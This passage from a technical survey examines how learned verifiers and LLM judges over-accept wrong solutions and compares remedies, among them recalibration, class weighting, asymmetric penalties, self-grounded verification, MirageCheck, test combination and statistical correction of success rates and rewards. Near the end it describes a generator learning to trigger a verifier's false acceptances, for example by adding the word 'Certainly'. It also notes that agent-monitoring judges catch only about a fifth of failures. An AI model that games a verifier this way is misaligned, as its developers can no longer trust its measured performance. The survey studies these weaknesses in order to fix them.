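new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × old score + B))

If A is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the solutions or the AUC. Choosing a different threshold on the old scores could produce the same verdicts as recalibrating and then choosing a threshold. Recalibration is useful when the scores themselves matter, as in reinforcement learning, but it cannot make the verifier better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones.

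Andrade and colleagues tried this remedy on a judge that rated attempts at VisualWebArena tasks from 1 to 10. They fitted the curve and chose the threshold on 605 attempts, then tested on the rest. The true positive rate stayed at 92%, and the true negative rate rose only from 37% to 40%. The judge had given 74% of the attempts a score in the top tenth of the scale, and no threshold can separate attempts with the same score.

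Scoring each attempt by the share of eight judge verdicts that were "success" gave finer distinctions. Recalibrating these shares changed TPR from 92% to 77% and TNR from 41% to 68%, so balanced accuracy rose by 6 points. The balance between the rates depended on the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5 instead, TPR was 86% and TNR 57%, and balanced accuracy was still 5 points higher than with a single verdict, though Andrade and colleagues warn that a poor threshold can eliminate the gains. The extra verdicts seem to have provided most of the improvement, and they required eight times as many judgements. The conditions were also favourable, with nearly equal classes and the same kind of task in fitting and testing.

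### Weighting the classes in training

Instead of changing the number of examples in each class, a developer can change how much each example counts. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) did this for a small network that reads a reasoning model's internal activations and predicts whether its intermediate answers are correct. Most of the answers were correct, so the network used a weighted loss:

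loss = −[w α y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here w is the number of incorrect examples divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a setting the developer can adjust. With 700 correct and 300 incorrect examples, w is 3/7. If α is 1, the correct examples have a total weight of 300, the same as the incorrect ones.

Counting an example three times in the loss is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. Weighting therefore has the same ideal result as random resampling:

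score(x) = α p₁(x) / (α p₁(x) + p₀(x))

This is the score of an ideal verifier trained at a ratio of α:1. Class weights, like the training ratio, add a constant to all the log-odds, so in theory they can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

Resampling and weighting can differ in practice. Balancing the classes by discarding examples wastes data, while repeating a few examples makes memorisation more likely. Weighting avoids both problems, but a very large weight on a rare class can make training updates erratic. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on the incentives that training creates, finds an advantage for resampling mainly in problems with more than two classes, where it can represent more complicated preferences between errors.

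There is little experimental evidence from verifiers. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a language model both to solve problems and to score its own solutions, using the probability it assigns to one chosen token at the end. Weighting the classes reduced the bias towards the more common class in a 7-billion-parameter model, and reasoning accuracy stayed high. This result supports weighting as a remedy for unequal class sizes, but it does not address an accuracy gap that remains when the classes are equal in size. In that case w is 1, so weighting has no effect unless the developer also changes α.

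### Choosing different examples

Class weights multiply the verifier's odds that a solution is correct by the same number for every solution. Adding harder incorrect examples to the training set lowers those odds most for solutions that resemble plausible errors.

Even so, harder incorrect examples may not improve an ideal verifier. Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and plausible errors make up 80% of the incorrect ones but only 30% of the errors in use. In the theoretical example, the cutoff rises to 0.31, which gives a TPR of 76% and a TNR of 83%. The verifier only becomes stricter, so the gap shrinks from +25 points to −7 but balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 79%. Harder examples improve discrimination only if they make the model use evidence it would otherwise ignore, for example by checking a program's edge cases as well as whether it runs.

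*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) trained a verifier to decide whether an image contains the object that a phrase describes, then retrained it with two kinds of harder negative example. Neither kind raised the rejection rate on 1,105 difficult test images, which contained an object of the right category but not the one described. Matching the training negatives to those in a harder benchmark made the verifier more likely to reject, but no better at ranking present objects above absent ones.

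For solution verifiers, the closest evidence comes from the mathematics experiment that checked proposed errors before training. This raised TNR at a fixed TPR, so the verifier got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the gain came from cleaner examples, not harder ones. Neither experiment gives both TPR and TNR for the same solution verifier trained once with easy errors and once with hard ones.

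Developers can also cap the number of examples each problem contributes. This stops a few problems with hundreds of failed attempts from dominating the incorrect class, but the verifier can still use a problem's difficulty as a cue to whether a solution is correct.

Pairing does remove that cue. If every problem contributes one correct and one incorrect solution, the problem alone gives no information about the label. The cost is that problems with only one kind of outcome drop out. If the generator succeeds with probability s on each of k attempts, the chance of getting both outcomes is:

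1 − sᵏ − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 16 attempts, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect solution to pair is almost 100% for a problem that the generator solves half the time, but only 28% for one that it solves 2% of the time. The training set therefore loses many of the hardest problems, where a verifier may be most needed. Pairing is also not enough on its own, since the judges that Singh and colleagues trained entirely on pairs still lost accuracy when the generator became stronger.

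### Penalising false acceptances more heavily

When a verifier learns by reinforcement, the developer can set a different penalty for each kind of error. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, did this for a language model that learns mathematics without an answer key, acting as both generator and verifier. What happens to a question depends on how many of the model's sampled solutions agree:

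- If at least 60% agree, the method treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to train the verifier.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. Among the candidates accepted more than half the time, the one with the most votes becomes the label. If the verifier accepts none, the method skips the question.
- Between these limits, the method trains the generator on the majority answer without using the verifier.

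A verdict that matches the label earns +1. A false acceptance earns −0.8, a false rejection −0.3, and a badly formatted response −1.

These rewards imply a threshold. If a solution has probability c of being correct, accepting it earns c − 0.8(1 − c) on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − c) − 0.3c. Accepting pays more when:

c > 1.8 / 3.1 ≈ 0.58

The penalties therefore have the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.58, a small change. In the theoretical example, this would lower TPR from 97% to 94% and raise TNR from 72% to 74%. Making the two rates equal would take a penalty of about 2.1 for each false acceptance, if the other rewards stayed the same.

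Li and colleagues also normalise the rewards for each prompt, which could weaken the effect further. If they normalise separately for each candidate answer, the size of the penalty makes no difference unless some responses are badly formatted. Each well-formatted verdict on a candidate earns one of two rewards, and after normalisation only the shares of right and wrong verdicts matter. The unequal penalties can work as intended only if the normalisation covers several candidates together.

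In the paper's experiment, the false positive ratio fell to about 0.6 with unequal penalties and stayed higher with equal ones. If this ratio is the false acceptance rate, the verifier still accepted most incorrect answers. The paper does not report the false rejection rate separately. It plots the sum of false acceptances and false rejections, but only to compare a verifier that keeps learning with a frozen one. The results therefore do not show whether the unequal penalties helped the verifier tell correct answers from incorrect ones or only made it stricter.

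The full method, which also rewarded solutions of varied length, raised the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base to 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for training on majority answers alone. No run measured the generator's accuracy after changing only the penalties.

### Describing success before judging

Changing how the verifier reaches its verdict has produced better evidence of improved discrimination. Andrade and colleagues proposed self-grounded verification in July 2025 as a cure for the over-acceptance they had measured in judges of web and computer agents. It has two steps:

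1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, but not what the agent did, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task.
2. The model receives this description along with the agent's full trajectory and gives its verdict.

The method needs no labels or training. It raised TNR in all 14 judge set-ups, by 8 to 25 points. TPR fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 of them and rose by 3 in the other. The table shows five of them:

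| Judge | TPR before | TPR after | TNR before | TNR after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% | +8 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% | +39 | +12 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% | +56 | +27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 89% | 44% | 54% | +48 | +35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% | +62 | +39 |

The new procedure does more than apply a stricter threshold. On the VisualWebArena test attempts, it gave a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 71% with one verdict per attempt, both higher than the recalibrated judge's rates with eight verdicts. Combining the two remedies by recalibrating eight verdicts from the new procedure gave a TPR of 79% and a TNR of 78%, which nearly closed the remaining gap between the two rates.

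The description and the verdict need separate steps. When one judge wrote both in a single response, its true negative rate (TNR) rose only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same instructions into two steps raised it to 67%, and writing special instructions for the first step raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that a model that can see the trajectory writes a description to match it. Giving the judge a web search tool instead did not help, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. When a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Lite, wrote the description, the judge's TNR was still 69%.

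The higher TNR also helped agents that received the judge's feedback while working. An agent on VisualWebArena completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with feedback from the ordinary judge and 54% with the new procedure. Compared with the agent alone, token use was 1.5 times as high with the ordinary judge and 2.2 times as high with the new procedure. False rejections did little damage here because the agent could continue working. The judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure.

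### Testing for a specific difference

Self-grounded verification worked less well in an outside test. *Verification Mirage* applied it to six models answering questions about medical images and compared it with a new procedure, MirageCheck, which re-examines only the answers the verifier has accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the two answers differ, the model identifies a visible feature of the image that would distinguish them. In a fresh context, it looks for that feature without seeing either answer. It then decides which answer the observation supports, and the acceptance stands only if that is the original answer.

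The paper gives balanced accuracy and the false acceptance rate, from which TPR follows. The averages over all models and datasets are:

| Procedure | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | 84% | 27% | 55.5% |
| Self-grounded verification | 74% | 41% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 60% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck almost removes the average accuracy gap between correct and incorrect solutions, but its accuracy on both is poor. It still accepts about 40% of wrong answers and rejects 38% of right ones.

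MirageCheck can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it cannot lower TNR. It adds information only if it rejects right answers less often than wrong ones. If the ordinary verifier had withdrawn acceptances at random until its TNR reached 60%, its TPR would have dropped to about 46%. MirageCheck's TPR was 62%, so the visual check does add information. The exception is MedXpert-QA, the dataset with the lowest balanced accuracy, where MirageCheck mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. It falsely accepted 42% of wrong answers there, compared with 56% for self-grounded verification, but balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 52.5% to 51.8%.

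The models also used the verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary verification but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck. Better verdicts prevented the decline but produced almost no net gain, and MirageCheck adds several model calls for each accepted answer.

### Combining a learned verifier with tests

For software, running the code provides evidence that a verifier cannot get from reading it. Jain and colleagues combined their learned verifier, trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, with existing regression tests and ten new tests written by a specially trained agent. The regression tests check that a patch has not broken anything, and the new tests target the problem in the task.

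The system keeps only the patches that the learned verifier scores highest, filters them with the regression tests, and ranks the rest by:

combined score = number of new tests passed + learned verifier's score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot outweigh a whole test. The tests determine the order, and the learned verifier breaks ties.

When choosing from 26 attempts at each task, the learned verifier alone selected a correct patch for 42.8% of tasks, the tests alone for 43.7%, and the two together for 51.0%. Each covers a weakness of the other. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, which left many ties. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. Removing low-scoring patches first limits the damage from such tests.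 Without this step, the combined method's success rate was 49.8%.

The extra tests take compute, but they can improve results more than extra attempts would for the same compute. Going from 16 to 21 attempts per task raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent, which usually take less compute than attempts, raised it to 49.3%. These results measure selection and don't include TPR or TNR, so they show that the combination ranks patches better, but not how it changes the class gap.

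### Correcting a reported success rate

A developer who cannot improve the verifier can still correct the conclusions drawn from its verdicts. Suppose that a verifier accepts a share a of a generator's solutions, and the true success rate is θ. The accepted share is:

a = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the success rate gives:

θ = (a + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models. The developer estimates TPR and TNR on a labelled calibration set and puts them into the formula. In the earlier table of 1,000 solutions, the verifier accepted 36%, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. The formula gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 10%, which is the true success rate.

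The denominator is Youden's index, J. When TPR + TNR equals 1, the verifier accepts the same share of correct and incorrect solutions, so a says nothing about θ and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the stronger condition that the judge must do better than random guessing. Close to 1, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. Using SE for standard error, the uncertainty is approximately:

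SE of θ = √[(SE of a)² + θ² (SE of TPR)² + (1 − θ)² (SE of TNR)²] / J

The table gives the 95% margin of error when half of 1,000 new solutions are correct and the calibration set has 100 solutions of each class:

| TPR | TNR | J | Margin of error on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.6 | ±10 points |
| 95% | 35% | 0.3 | ±19 points |
| 90% | 20% | 0.1 | ±54 points |

For comparison, labelling 200 of the new solutions at random and ignoring the verifier would give a margin of ±7 points. The correction is therefore worth using mainly when the developer can reuse one calibration set many times. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an alternative, PPI++, for cases where the labelled solutions come from the same generator:

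θ = share correct among labelled solutions + λ × (share accepted among new solutions − share accepted among labelled solutions)

The method chooses λ to reduce the variance. If the verifier is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate is the share of labelled solutions that are correct, which avoids an unstable division.

Reusing a calibration set for another generator works only if TPR and TNR stay the same, and the experiments with stronger generators showed that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a developer measures a TNR of 68% on a weak generator and uses that figure for a strong one, on which the real TNR is 17%. If TPR is 90% on both and the strong generator's true success rate is 60%, the verifier accepts 87% of its solutions. Correcting with the old TNR gives an estimated success rate of 95%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 87%.

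The correction is safer when J is high and the calibration set resembles the material being verified. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study, gives an example from outside verification.

That study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others, so J was 0.84. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, with confidence intervals that allowed for uncertainty in both rates. They still had to assume that the rates were the same across all the pairs.

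*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges that monitor AI agents handling customer transactions and found that they caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports a failure rate near zero, nothing can be inferred about the true rate, which only independent human labels can establish.

### Correcting the training reward

The same idea applies to single rewards in reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues proposed two corrections. The "backward" correction replaces the verifier's reward R, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, with:

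corrected reward = (R − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90%, an accepted solution receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier. As before, a small denominator makes the rewards noisy. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 20%, the reward is 2 for an accepted solution and −8 for a rejected one, so single verdicts cause very large and mostly random updates.

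The "forward" correction avoids the division and needs only the TPR. It gives accepted solutions a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected ones a weight of −TPR. Correct solutions have an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones an average of −J, so training pushes in the right direction on average. With a TPR of 80%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so most of the learning comes from rejected solutions, much as in the negative-only method that Xu and colleagues proposed.

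Neither correction works if the developer applies it before GRPO's usual normalisation, because normalising the two corrected values produces the same advantages as normalising the uncorrected ones. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after this step.

To estimate the TPR during training, they send a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to a small language model for an "appeal". If the checker accepts 300 answers, and appeals on a tenth of the rejected ones overturn 5, there are about 50 false rejections. The TPR is then roughly 300/350, or 86%, assuming that all the accepted answers and all the successful appeals are correct. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training:

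| Generator | Rules only | Rules, with appeals changing the reward | Rules, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the appeals directly as rewards lowered accuracy for three of the four generators, perhaps because the small language model also accepted wrong answers. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar second check, so the benefit of appeals seems to depend on the model that reviews them.

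The corrections also helped when the error rates varied. In one test, the checker accepted 20% of incorrect answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The fall without correction is surprising because J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), in which case the simple theory predicts slower improvement. The corrected runs also skipped the usual normalisation, which may explain part of their advantage. A run that skipped the normalisation without correcting for errors would separate the two effects.

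The backward correction performed worse when the researchers overestimated the error rates, because this makes its denominator too small. The forward correction's performance changed little when its estimate of the true positive rate was somewhat wrong.

Neither method can fix false acceptances that the generator learns to trigger, because both formulas always give an accepted solution a higher value than a rejected one. If the verifier accepts every answer containing "Certainly", a wrong answer with that word still gets a higher value than a wrong answer without it, whatever error rates the developer inserts. Preventing this requires a verifier that rejects wrong answers even when they contain the word.
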